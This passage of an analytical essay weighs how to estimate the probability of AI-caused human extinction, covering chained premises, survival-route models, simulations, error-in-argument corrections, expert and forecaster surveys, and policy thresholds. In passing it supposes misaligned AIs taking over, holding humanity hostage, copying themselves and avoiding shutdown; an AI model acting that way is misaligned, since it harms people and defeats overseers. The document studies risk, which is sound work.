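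The correction changes the total less than one might expect. If the failure of ordinary training lowers the probability of the third escape to 40 percent, the total rises to 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 5.2 percent. If it lowers that probability to 10 percent, the total is 7.8 percent. Most of the remaining gap between this estimate and MIRI's position comes from the second escape, the 70 percent chance that ordinary training is enough. That is a disagreement about AI, which a rule for multiplying probabilities can't resolve.

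Harms's list of missing routes includes people using an aligned AI to commit a horrific act, a single rogue AI holding humanity hostage while most AIs are well behaved, and a gradual loss of power to machines that outcompete people. The first does not count against the 2.6 percent, because Bentham's Bulldog meant that figure to cover only misalignment and gives misuse a separate 8 percent. A legislator who wants the total risk from AI should add the two, which gives roughly 10 percent, rather than quote the smaller figure alone. The lone rogue is a better objection, because the second escape requires only that the large majority of AIs turn out safe, which might not be enough if one exception could kill everyone.

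The charge of middling numbers is harder to prove. Harms objects to a remark by Bentham's Bulldog that there is considerable uncertainty if one takes "the outside view on each step". Taking an outside view means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out, without considering its details. Harms argues that nobody has an outside view of a world that they have specified in detail. In his example, humanity must survive superintelligence in 2026, then in 2027, and so on for a century. If 99 percent seems a cautious guess for each year, the chance that AI kills everyone within the century is 63 percent. Multiplying many cautious guesses can therefore make either survival or doom look unlikely.

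This shows that the habit is dangerous but doesn't show that Bentham's Bulldog's figures are wrong. Harms does the same thing. He breaks the fourth escape into five requirements: the AI must be frightening, people must notice, they must unite against it, they must win, and they must then keep the technology banned more or less permanently. At 80 percent each, the product is about a third, so he calls Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of 60 percent "insanely overconfident". But a world that has noticed the danger and united against it is more likely to win and to keep the ban. An estimate of 60 percent requires an average of 90 percent per step, which is optimistic but not insane.

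A better test for middling numbers is to merge the stages and see whether the result is still believable. Harms recommends using just two stages, whether humanity builds superintelligence and whether things turn out fine if it does. On Bentham's Bulldog's numbers, once someone has built the dangerous kind of AI, the probability of disaster is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.9 percent. This commits him to 97 percent confidence that humanity would escape disaster from misalignment in that case. Harms considers anyone who puts the probability of disaster below 5 percent at this point overconfident or uninformed. A reader who accepts the individual numbers but would hesitate to say "97 percent" outright has found an inconsistency and should go back over the stages. The reader's direct estimate could also be wrong, because it may overlook some of the ways things could go well.

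### When the premises share a cause

Failing to update causes the largest errors when several premises depend on the same hidden fact. As an artificial example, suppose an argument for doom has four premises, and the world is equally likely to be "hard" or "easy". Each premise has a probability of 90 percent in a hard world and 30 percent in an easy one. Someone who does not know which world this is will give each premise, taken alone, the average of 60 percent.

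Multiplying the averages gives 0.6^4, or 13 percent. The correct calculation works out each world separately and then averages the results:

½ × 0.9^4 + ½ × 0.3^4 = ½ × 0.656 + ½ × 0.008 = 0.33

The true probability is 33 percent, two and a half times the naive answer. The chain rule gives the same answer if the person updates at each step instead of making Silver's mistake and using 60 percent for all four premises. The first premise has a probability of 60 percent. If it turns out true, the odds that the world is hard become three to one, so the second premise has a probability of 75 percent. By the same reasoning, the third rises to 84 percent and the fourth to 88 percent, and 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.84 × 0.88 is 0.33.

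AI risk plausibly involves some hidden facts of this kind. If training shapes an AI's outward behaviour but leaves its goals more or less arbitrary, then ordinary training will fail, and many of the more sophisticated methods that build on it will probably fail too. If companies and governments are careless, they are likely to deploy unsafe systems and ignore the warnings. In each case, learning that one safeguard has failed should make us more pessimistic about the next.

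Dependence can also work the other way. A blatantly misaligned AI might be easier to catch than a subtly misaligned one, and it would frighten more people into supporting a ban. The failure of alignment would then make the fourth escape on Bentham's Bulldog's list more likely to succeed. The estimator therefore has to say how the premises are linked, because knowing only that they are linked isn't enough to judge whether an estimate is too high or too low.

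### Starting from the ways to survive

Someone who expects disaster has to defend each of Carlsmith's premises, while a critic only has to doubt a few. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, reverses this by asking how humanity might survive. It identifies four main routes. In a technical plateau, scientific obstacles stop AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research into AI that powerful. Under alignment, powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying us. Under oversight, people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

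Doom occurs only if every route to survival fails. The authors compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where humanity survives if any coin lands heads. They also borrow an image from accident prevention, where a hazard passes through a stack of Swiss cheese slices only if the holes line up. The probability of doom is the chance that the first route fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. The authors look ahead a few thousand years and count extinction, near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as doom, but not mere political control by AI.

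The paper works out the result for several imaginary people. The table gives each person's probability that a route succeeds, given that the routes above it have failed.

| Route to survival | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Believer in a ban | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
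| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of doom | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist's and the pessimist's probabilities differ by a factor of nine for each route and by a factor of 6,561 for doom. The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist, who puts each route at between 5 and 25 percent. It gives the resulting probability of doom as 24 to 81 percent, but the lower figure should be 32 percent (0.75^4).

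Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is at least 5 percent. Suppose that the two plateaus together have an 80 percent chance of saving us. There is then a 20 percent chance that extremely powerful AI arrives, and to keep the risk of doom below 5 percent, we must be more than 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will work. They think that each route faces serious difficulties. A ban needs the whole world to agree, although every country has a reason to defect. Oversight has to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, while new capabilities keep making old safety methods inadequate.

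The arithmetic is right, but the 5 percent depends on how convincing those difficulties are. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) denies that Cappelen and colleagues have shown that powerful AIs would enter into destructive conflict with humanity, since states have conflicting goals but do not usually annihilate each other. In their replies to critics, Cappelen and colleagues answer that deterrence keeps the peace between states of comparable strength, and that humans may have no way to deter a superintelligence. They add that they never claimed alignment was very unlikely, only that their challenges lower its probability. Someone could accept that modest claim and still be 75 percent confident that alignment or oversight will hold.

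Bentham's Bulldog's five escapes are also survival stories, and he multiplied their probabilities of failure, so the mathematics is the same. The new framing matters because it changes which mistakes people are likely to make. The philosopher Leonard Dung points out that someone who lists routes to survival will probably forget a few and so overestimate the chance of doom, while someone who lists arguments for doom will forget some of those and underestimate it. He proposes doing both, using survival stories to set an upper bound and arguments for doom to set a lower bound. If a person's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

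Dung's example of a forgotten route to survival is a world with many superhuman AIs, most or all of them misaligned, where none can take over because the others would stop it. He says that adding an "anything else" category would not help, since nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they have not thought of. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their figure is an upper bound and would gladly add Dung's route as a fifth, but they doubt that they have missed much. They argue that someone guessing whether a friend will come to a party can consider just illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, and will usually guess well even though the list is incomplete. Giving the fifth route a 20 percent chance would lower the moderate optimist's figure from 6.25 to 5 percent and the pessimist's from 66 to 52 percent.

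They are not sure that a world of many AIs is safer, either. If half of the AIs are aligned and they all bargain peacefully, humanity might survive with about half of the resources, whereas with a single AI it would have a 50% chance of surviving. But the AIs might fight instead. The misaligned ones might find it easy to kill everyone even with aligned ones around, or the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe reduces their capability.

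Another weakness of the upper bound is that it assumes each route, once it succeeds, saves humanity. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, doubts this for dangers that build up gradually. Before the financial crisis, banks became fragile over decades as they cut their cash reserves, and no single bank brought the system down. AI that never becomes extremely powerful might weaken political, economic and military institutions in a similar way, so that a later shock is fatal. Cappelen and colleagues reply that AI which causes extinction over centuries counts as powerful enough to do so, so this would not be a plateau on their definition. That saves the model, but a reader who had pictured a plateau as "AI stays roughly as it is now" must lower its probability to exclude the worlds in which such AI slowly destroys us. Harms's lone rogue raises the same problem for alignment,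 if that route counts as a success when only most AIs are aligned.

The bounds are also only as accurate as the estimates behind them. Someone who overrates each route to survival will get an "upper bound" that is too low. We can't directly compare Carlsmith's 5 percent with the survival-stories figures, because his estimate covers only the period up to 2070 and those figures cover thousands of years. To use Dung's method properly, one person would have to make both estimates for the same period and the same kind of disaster.

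### Spreading each premise over a range

All the estimates so far use a single number for each premise, although the people who supply the numbers are usually unsure of them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds that work on catastrophic AI risk mostly conveys such uncertainty through narrative or a choice of scenarios, without modelling it explicitly. *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022), by an Effective Altruism Forum user writing as Froolow, is an exception. Froolow collected many people's probabilities for the steps of Carlsmith's argument and ran a simulation thousands of times. Each run drew a value for every step from the spread of answers and multiplied the values, and together the runs produced a distribution of possible risks. Froolow concluded that the risk from out-of-control AI is more likely than not below 3 percent.

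The earlier example with four premises shows where a result like this comes from. This time let each premise be 90 percent or 30 percent with equal chances, but independently of the others, so that there is no common cause. There are sixteen equally likely combinations:

| Premises at 90% | Combinations | Product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.8% |
| One | 4 | 2.4% |
| Two | 6 | 7.3% |
| Three | 4 | 21.9% |
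| Four | 1 | 65.6% |

The median, or middle value, of the sixteen products is 7.3 percent. The mean is 13 percent, the same as we get by multiplying the 60 percent averages. When the premises vary independently, spreading their probabilities out around the same averages always leaves the mean unchanged. It usually lowers the median, because one low factor is enough to make a product small. The gap between the two grows with more premises or wider ranges.

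Froolow's title alludes to *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, in which Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord applied the same idea to the puzzle of why we see no aliens. Multiplying best guesses for the steps towards intelligent life can imply a galaxy full of civilisations. If wide ranges replace those guesses, the average number of civilisations may still be large, but there is a substantial chance that we are alone. That chance is what matters for this puzzle, so looking at the whole distribution dissolves the paradox.

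A decision about AI risk should instead use the mean. Suppose there are ten revolvers, nine of them empty and one fully loaded. Someone picks one at random, points it at you and offers you money to let them pull the trigger. The median risk is zero because most of the revolvers are empty, but your chance of being shot is 10 percent, and that is the figure to weigh against the money. Similarly, for someone who thinks the risk from AI is probably tiny but possibly enormous, the overall probability of disaster is the average of those possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Even if we probably live in a low-risk world, the risk for anyone who has to decide now can be several times higher than the median.

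Froolow's headline summary was a geometric mean of odds, a kind of average that forecasters often use to combine several people's opinions about one event. It has some merit for that purpose, but like the median, it is a poor summary of one person's uncertainty about a risk because it gives too much weight to the lowest values. In the revolver example, it would also be zero.

The mean can also mislead, because it stays the same only if the premises vary independently. In the previous example, where the premises shared a common cause, it rose from 13 to 33 percent. Simulations that draw each premise separately can miss this effect. They often pair one respondent's pessimistic answer about alignment with another's optimistic answer about whether AI could win a conflict, even though people who are pessimistic about one may tend to be pessimistic about the other. Keeping each respondent's answers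 together would preserve that pattern.

The rest of the distribution is still useful. If most of the risk comes from a small number of very dangerous possible worlds, research that could determine whether we are in one of them is very valuable. The simulation also shows which premises matter most, but not whether they are the right premises. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in an argument from the chance that the argument itself is flawed. Averaging over the uncertainty in the numbers does not account for that chance.

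## Allowing for errors in the argument itself

Suppose a report on some feared catastrophe calculates its probability as one in a billion. Ord and colleagues warn against simply adopting that number. The report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound, and no argument can fully allow for the chance that it is itself mistaken. Someone who has to make a decision needs the probability without that assumption. If X is the catastrophe and A means "the argument is sound", then

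P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". The report supplies only P(X|A). The reader has to supply P(not A), the chance of a flaw, and P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if there is one. If both are one in a thousand, the total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe then happened, the likeliest explanation would be a mistake in the report.

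This formula makes it easy to count the same doubt twice. Someone who has multiplied out a list of uncertain premises, as Bentham's Bulldog did, has already allowed for the doubts they know about, so their P(not A) should cover only what the multiplication left out, such as a missing premise or a word that changes meaning partway through the argument. Someone who judges the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a whole should also include the chance of false premises in P(not A).

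### The collider safety reports

The main test case for the formula is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva. Before it started, critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had assumed that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts. But two physicists had proposed using colliders to test that theory, so critics asked whether it was safe to rely on the theory.

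Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 with three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. Several theories imply that the black holes would decay. If they did not, they would probably keep their electric charge, and then similar black holes made by cosmic rays would have been just as dangerous to the Earth. If they neither decayed nor kept their charge, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet has left, or similar ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues think the three arguments together are much stronger than any one of them.

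Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. The article objects that the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the estimate itself. Even if only one in a trillion arguments of this quality contained a serious flaw, 10^-40 would be almost useless as an estimate of the real risk.

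Ord and colleagues therefore asked how reliable the safety argument would have to be. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine, P(X|not A) × P(not A) would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and nobody had offered grounds for a figure that low. They concluded that the safety report should not have settled the question, though they did not claim that disaster was likely. The collider has since run for years without harm, but we should have expected that whether the risk was one in a million or one in a hundred.

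The safety case for an older American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), contained a mistake. Some people feared that the collider would create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the whole planet into more of the same. An influential analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, there would be a 0.3 percent chance that the analysis was wrong somewhere. The safety case also relied on the Earth and Moon having survived billions of years of cosmic rays. In 2005, when the machine had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this was weaker evidence than it seemed, because observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so fixing the flaw revealed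 no danger.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. Their reply doesn't apply to the LHC, because physicists could describe in some detail how it might cause a disaster.

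They also apply their method to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The risk reported as one in a billion in the earlier example should still be put at about one in ten million, a hundred times the reported figure.

### How often careful people make mistakes

No one has directly measured how often risk assessments are wrong, so Ord and colleagues use evidence from other fields. One study of a large biomedical database estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a lower bound on serious errors, because a paper can be badly wrong without being retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations, even though such mistakes can kill. About 11 percent of the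 statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes mistakes in an argument's calculations, model and underlying theory. A calculation mistake lost NASA a Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. A modelling mistake affected the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin's mistake was in the theory. He used the best physics of his day to calculate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats rock. The probability that the whole argument is sound is the chance that the theory is adequate, times the chance that the model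 is adequate given the theory, times the chance that the calculations are correct.

These error rates come from fields that aren't much like AI forecasting, but they are useful as a lower bound because they describe work with data and equations that other people could check. The book's claims about an AI's goals rest largely on analogy, with no calculation for anyone to repeat, so it would be odd to think them more reliable than a published drug trial. Assuming a one in five chance of a serious flaw is therefore not harsh.

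### Near-certainty in both directions

Suppose an argument has an 80 percent chance of being sound. If it is sound, extinction is 99 percent likely, and if it is not, a reader would put the chance at 10 percent. The overall probability is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.10, or about 81 percent. Now suppose another argument puts the risk at one in a million but has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 1 percent. The overall risk is 0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01, or about one in 91,000, roughly eleven times the stated risk.

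The table shows what happens when the reader changes only the probability of doom given a flaw.

| Probability of doom if the argument is flawed | Argument for 99% doom, 80% likely to be sound | Argument for a one-in-a-million risk, 99.9% likely to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 79% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 81% | 1 in 9,900 |
| 50% | 89% | 1 in 2,000 |

Because any argument may contain an error, it is hard to be nearly certain of either extinction or safety. Someone who would otherwise put the risk of extinction at 10 percent, and who thinks an argument would make extinction certain if sound, needs to be almost 99 percent sure the argument is sound to reach 99 percent overall. For someone who would otherwise put the risk at 1 percent, an apparent proof of safety can lower it to one in a million only if the chance of a flaw in the proof is at most one in 10,000.

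The reassuring argument is far more sensitive than the pessimistic one to the guess about P(X|not A). In the table, changing that guess changes the reassuring argument's result by a factor of 500, while the pessimistic argument's result never drops below 79 percent. P(X|not A) is also the hardest number to set, because it is what the reader would believe about the danger if this particular argument had failed. That depends on the other arguments available and on which past cases seem comparable. Someone who compares superintelligence to earlier technologies, none of which has killed everyone, will probably expect less danger than someone who compares it to a more intelligent species and remembers what humans did to mammoths.

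To reduce the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the work independently and looking for separate arguments that reach the same answer. The defence of the LHC included later arguments to fall back on if earlier ones failed. The main argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has no such fallback, because each of its steps depends on the others.

### An objection that nobody has refuted

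Critics who apply the "no buts" standard treat an open objection as a reason to reject the argument. Häggström (2021) shows otherwise in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, which responds to an objection from Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They had argued that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When its defenders say that superintelligence would escape human control, they mean an ability that exceeds ours in every field, including ethics. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean only skill at getting what one wants. Müller and Cannon thought that an AI with the broader ability would realise that killing everyone is wrong.

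Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replies that an AI could understand human ethics and not care about it. But he admits that this reply fails if three disputed claims are all true: that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that whoever knows them must act on them. He doubts that all three are true but cannot rule it out, so he gives the combination a probability between zero and one. The objection therefore lowers the estimated risk from AI, but not to zero.

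For instance, suppose the risk is 50 percent if the objection is mistaken and zero if it is correct. A reader who gives the objection a 20 percent chance of being correct would put the risk at 40 percent. The reader would have to be more than 90 percent confident in the objection to put the risk below 5 percent. The risk may not be zero even if the objection is correct. Häggström points out that the true morality, if there is one, might favour replacing people with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

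Häggström counts the conclusion that AI poses a risk as correct if the probability is above zero. That standard is too low to justify a worldwide ban. He acknowledges that "nonzero" tends to sound like "tiny", and says his own estimate for the next hundred years was about 10 percent.

### What researchers and forecasters say

People can check for mistakes they have not noticed in their reasoning by seeing whether other informed people reach the same conclusion. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* recommends that people adjust their probabilities when others disagree, because their own judgement is fallible. It cites Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start with the same prior probabilities must have identical current probabilities if those current probabilities are common knowledge among them. Real people start with different priors, so the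 theorem does not require them to average their probabilities, but persistent disagreement does show that somebody has made a mistake or started from a poor prior.

The largest body of opinion comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes the results. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10 percent replied, and 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. In the main question, respondents estimated how likely future AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in the 2023 round, and the mean was 18.3 percent.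 Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

The question sets no deadline, and it covers existential risk, which includes disempowerment as well as extinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI leaves out disempowerment when he describes the median view as something like a 10 percent chance that AI "kills us all". The researchers gave their answers in December 2024, earlier than the publication date suggests. AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from.

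Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 round, and people may well give an outcome a higher probability when a survey asks about it directly. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer freely. The two findings are compatible because a person can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry more about deepfakes. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four differently worded questions in 2023 produced three medians of 5 percent and one of 10 percent, so the result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

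The median does not show how widely the researchers disagree. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 percent of the 1,321 answers in the 2023 data ran from 0 to 70 percent. Kauk put the same question to 241 AI models, and their median was also 10 percent, with a much narrower spread. These answers do not count as 241 more opinions, because Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or the like.

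Smaller polls from autumn 2026 show a similar range. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports a Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers, in which more than four in ten gave at least a 10 percent chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century. Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers answered 60 to 80 percent, others called the risk low, and some said nobody knows enough to give a number. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. His estimate is far more alarming than the 10 percent in the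 Cybernews survey, because it covers only extinction and only the next ten years.

Researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also questions superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. In FRI's 2022 tournament on existential risks, the estimates of superforecasters and subject experts differed roughly tenfold. FRI now also runs a standing panel of experts and forecasters. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, FRI asked in late spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Such a catastrophe could leave billions alive, so the answers are not estimates of extinction risk.

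Some panel questions do not ask for a probability. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's post presenting the panel, originally reported one result as a probability. After a critic objected, the institute corrected it to say that the average expert expected 23 percent of panellists to judge in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid".

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether sceptics and people concerned about AI risk would converge if they talked for long enough. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes the experiment, which ran in April and May 2023. The institute recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" experts, whom it found through the effective altruism movement and staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy. Over eight weeks the participants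 read background material, argued online and by video, and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

During the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The concerned group's estimate went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times, and many participants said the arguments made during the project weren't why they had changed their estimates.

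Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. Both also thought powerful AI was likely, with a median forecast of about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450. The groups gave fairly similar probabilities, 40 and 30 percent, to a broader set of outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction, a major fall in population and very low well-being.

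The two groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that often followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. The concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments more. The groups therefore disagreed about both P(A) and P(X|not A) in the formula, and neither disagreement seems likely to be settled quickly. One of the best cruxes the institute found was whether, by 2030, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI system had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that resolving this question would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups.

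Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34 percent said someone had changed their beliefs, 24 percent said no one had, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

### How far to defer

One commenter on the institute's post suggests that the concerned group may have had to rely on long theoretical arguments because the historical record counts against anyone who predicts a break with the past. Another commenter agrees that this is probably the explanation but says the sceptics' refusal to change their minds should still worry the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one failed to persuade people whom the institute had chosen largely for their forecasting record. The superforecasters also had little to lose by admitting a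 risk of 2 or 3 percent, whereas people who have devoted their careers to AI safety have a strong personal stake in its being important.

The sceptics' record on AI also has a weakness. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 follow-up to the 2022 tournament found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to AI benchmark results that then occurred. The guide is a secondary source, but AI researchers' own forecasts suggest the same problem. Portfolio reports that in 2022 they gave 2059 as the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2023 they said 2047, and in the latest round 2042. The samples differ from round to round, but because the date moved twelve years closer in a single year, the 2022 forecast was probably too late.

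Forecasters can underestimate how fast AI improves without underestimating how dangerous it is. A sceptic who gives a low figure because killing every human is physically difficult has no reason to change it when a model passes a mathematics test. But one who expects AI to take centuries to take over from humans does have a reason, because faster progress would bring some of that 30 percent thousand-year risk into this century. Nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, including the superforecasters, who earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years.

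Counting how many people hold each view doesn't solve the problem, because their views aren't independent. The concerned participants came largely from one intellectual community, and for both groups a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. An average across the two groups would also depend on how many people the institute chose to recruit for each.

A legislator can still use the figures by weighting each group's estimate by how likely that group is to have the better judgement. Giving the sceptics 90 percent of the weight and the concerned group 10 percent puts the risk by 2100 at 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.1 percent. To stay below 1 percent, the legislator would have to give the concerned group less than about 4 percent of the weight, which is hard to justify when the sceptics' side has underestimated AI before. The same method lowers very high estimates.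 Someone whom Yudkowsky and Soares have persuaded to put the risk at 95 percent, but who gives a fifth of the weight to people who put the same risk at 10 percent, should end up at 78 percent.

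## How high the probability must be for a given action

The legislator who weighted sceptics against worried experts arrived at a risk of 2.1 percent by 2100. Whether that is high enough to act on depends on the proposed action. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that because evidence never quite proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and that this judgement has to depend on how bad a mistake would be. We should be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. Philosophers now use the term inductive risk for the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting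 a true one.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let whoever has to act decide whether that is enough. The same hypothesis may matter to several decisions. A level of confidence high enough to justify giving a vaccine to animals may be too low to justify giving it to children, so no single standard of acceptance suits both.

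Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. He was right to the extent that somebody has to decide when to stop checking an estimate, and should check for longer when more depends on it. But Jeffrey's division of labour is the better guide for a legislator. One estimate of AI risk may inform decisions about a research grant, a licensing law and an airstrike, and an expert who says only that the danger is "unproven" has picked one standard for all three. People who apply the "no buts" standard do the same, requiring a probability close to 100 percent.

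### Deriving the threshold

An action threshold is the probability of disaster above which a given action is worth taking. Let p be the probability of disaster without the action, and L the loss if the disaster happens. The action costs C and reduces p by a fraction e, but it may also add r to the probability of an equally bad loss.

Without the action, the expected loss is pL. With it, people pay C, still face the part of the danger that the action failed to remove, and take on the new danger:

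C + (1 − e)pL + rL

The action pays when this is less than pL, which is the same as saying that epL is greater than C + rL. Dividing by eL gives the threshold:

p > (C/L + r) / e

Doctors have used a rule like this for half a century. In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer considered a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. If treatment gives a sick patient a benefit B and does a healthy one harm H, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds H/(B + H). When the benefit is nine times the harm, that threshold is 10 percent, so the doctor should treat many patients who are probably healthy. The formula above is the same rule. H is C + rL, the harm of acting when there was no danger, and B is eL − C − rL, the net benefit of acting when there was, so B + H is eL.

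Here are three actions with invented numbers.

| Action | Cost as a share of the loss (C/L) | Danger removed (e) | Danger added (r) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap safety rules that work fairly well | 1% | 50% | 0 | 2% |
| A national pause that other countries mostly ignore | 1% | 10% | 1% | 20% |
| A long worldwide ban that is costly, leaky and dangerous to enforce | 30% | 40% | 8% | 95% |

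Only the third action requires near-certainty. The legislator's 2.1 percent is just enough to justify the first, but the median AI researcher's 10 percent in the AI Impacts survey is only half of what the second requires. The first two actions cost the same, but the second's threshold is ten times as high because it achieves less and carries a risk of its own.

Kendiukhov asked critics of the book whether they think the ban is so harmful that only absolute certainty would justify it. Under this formula, a critic who says yes must believe that C/L + r is nearly as large as e. That belief is coherent, but the critic has to defend it with evidence about bans. If enforcing the third action added 10 percentage points of danger instead of 8, its threshold would be 100 percent. If it added more than 10, even certainty of doom would not justify it. Yudkowsky's remark about killing puppies to cure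 cancer describes the extreme case, where e is zero.

The formula also treats C as something people pay whatever happens. That fits a tax or a police force. It doesn't fit benefits that people give up, such as cures that a superintelligence might have found, because people whom the superintelligence would have killed were never going to enjoy the cures. If the whole cost is of that kind, and c stands for C/L, the threshold becomes:

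p > (c + r − cr) / (c + e − ce)

The required probability hardly changes for the first two actions, at 2 and 18 percent, but for the third it drops from 95 to 61 percent. A critic who says that a ban needs near-certainty because we would lose the benefits of superintelligence has to make this correction.

### What people dispute

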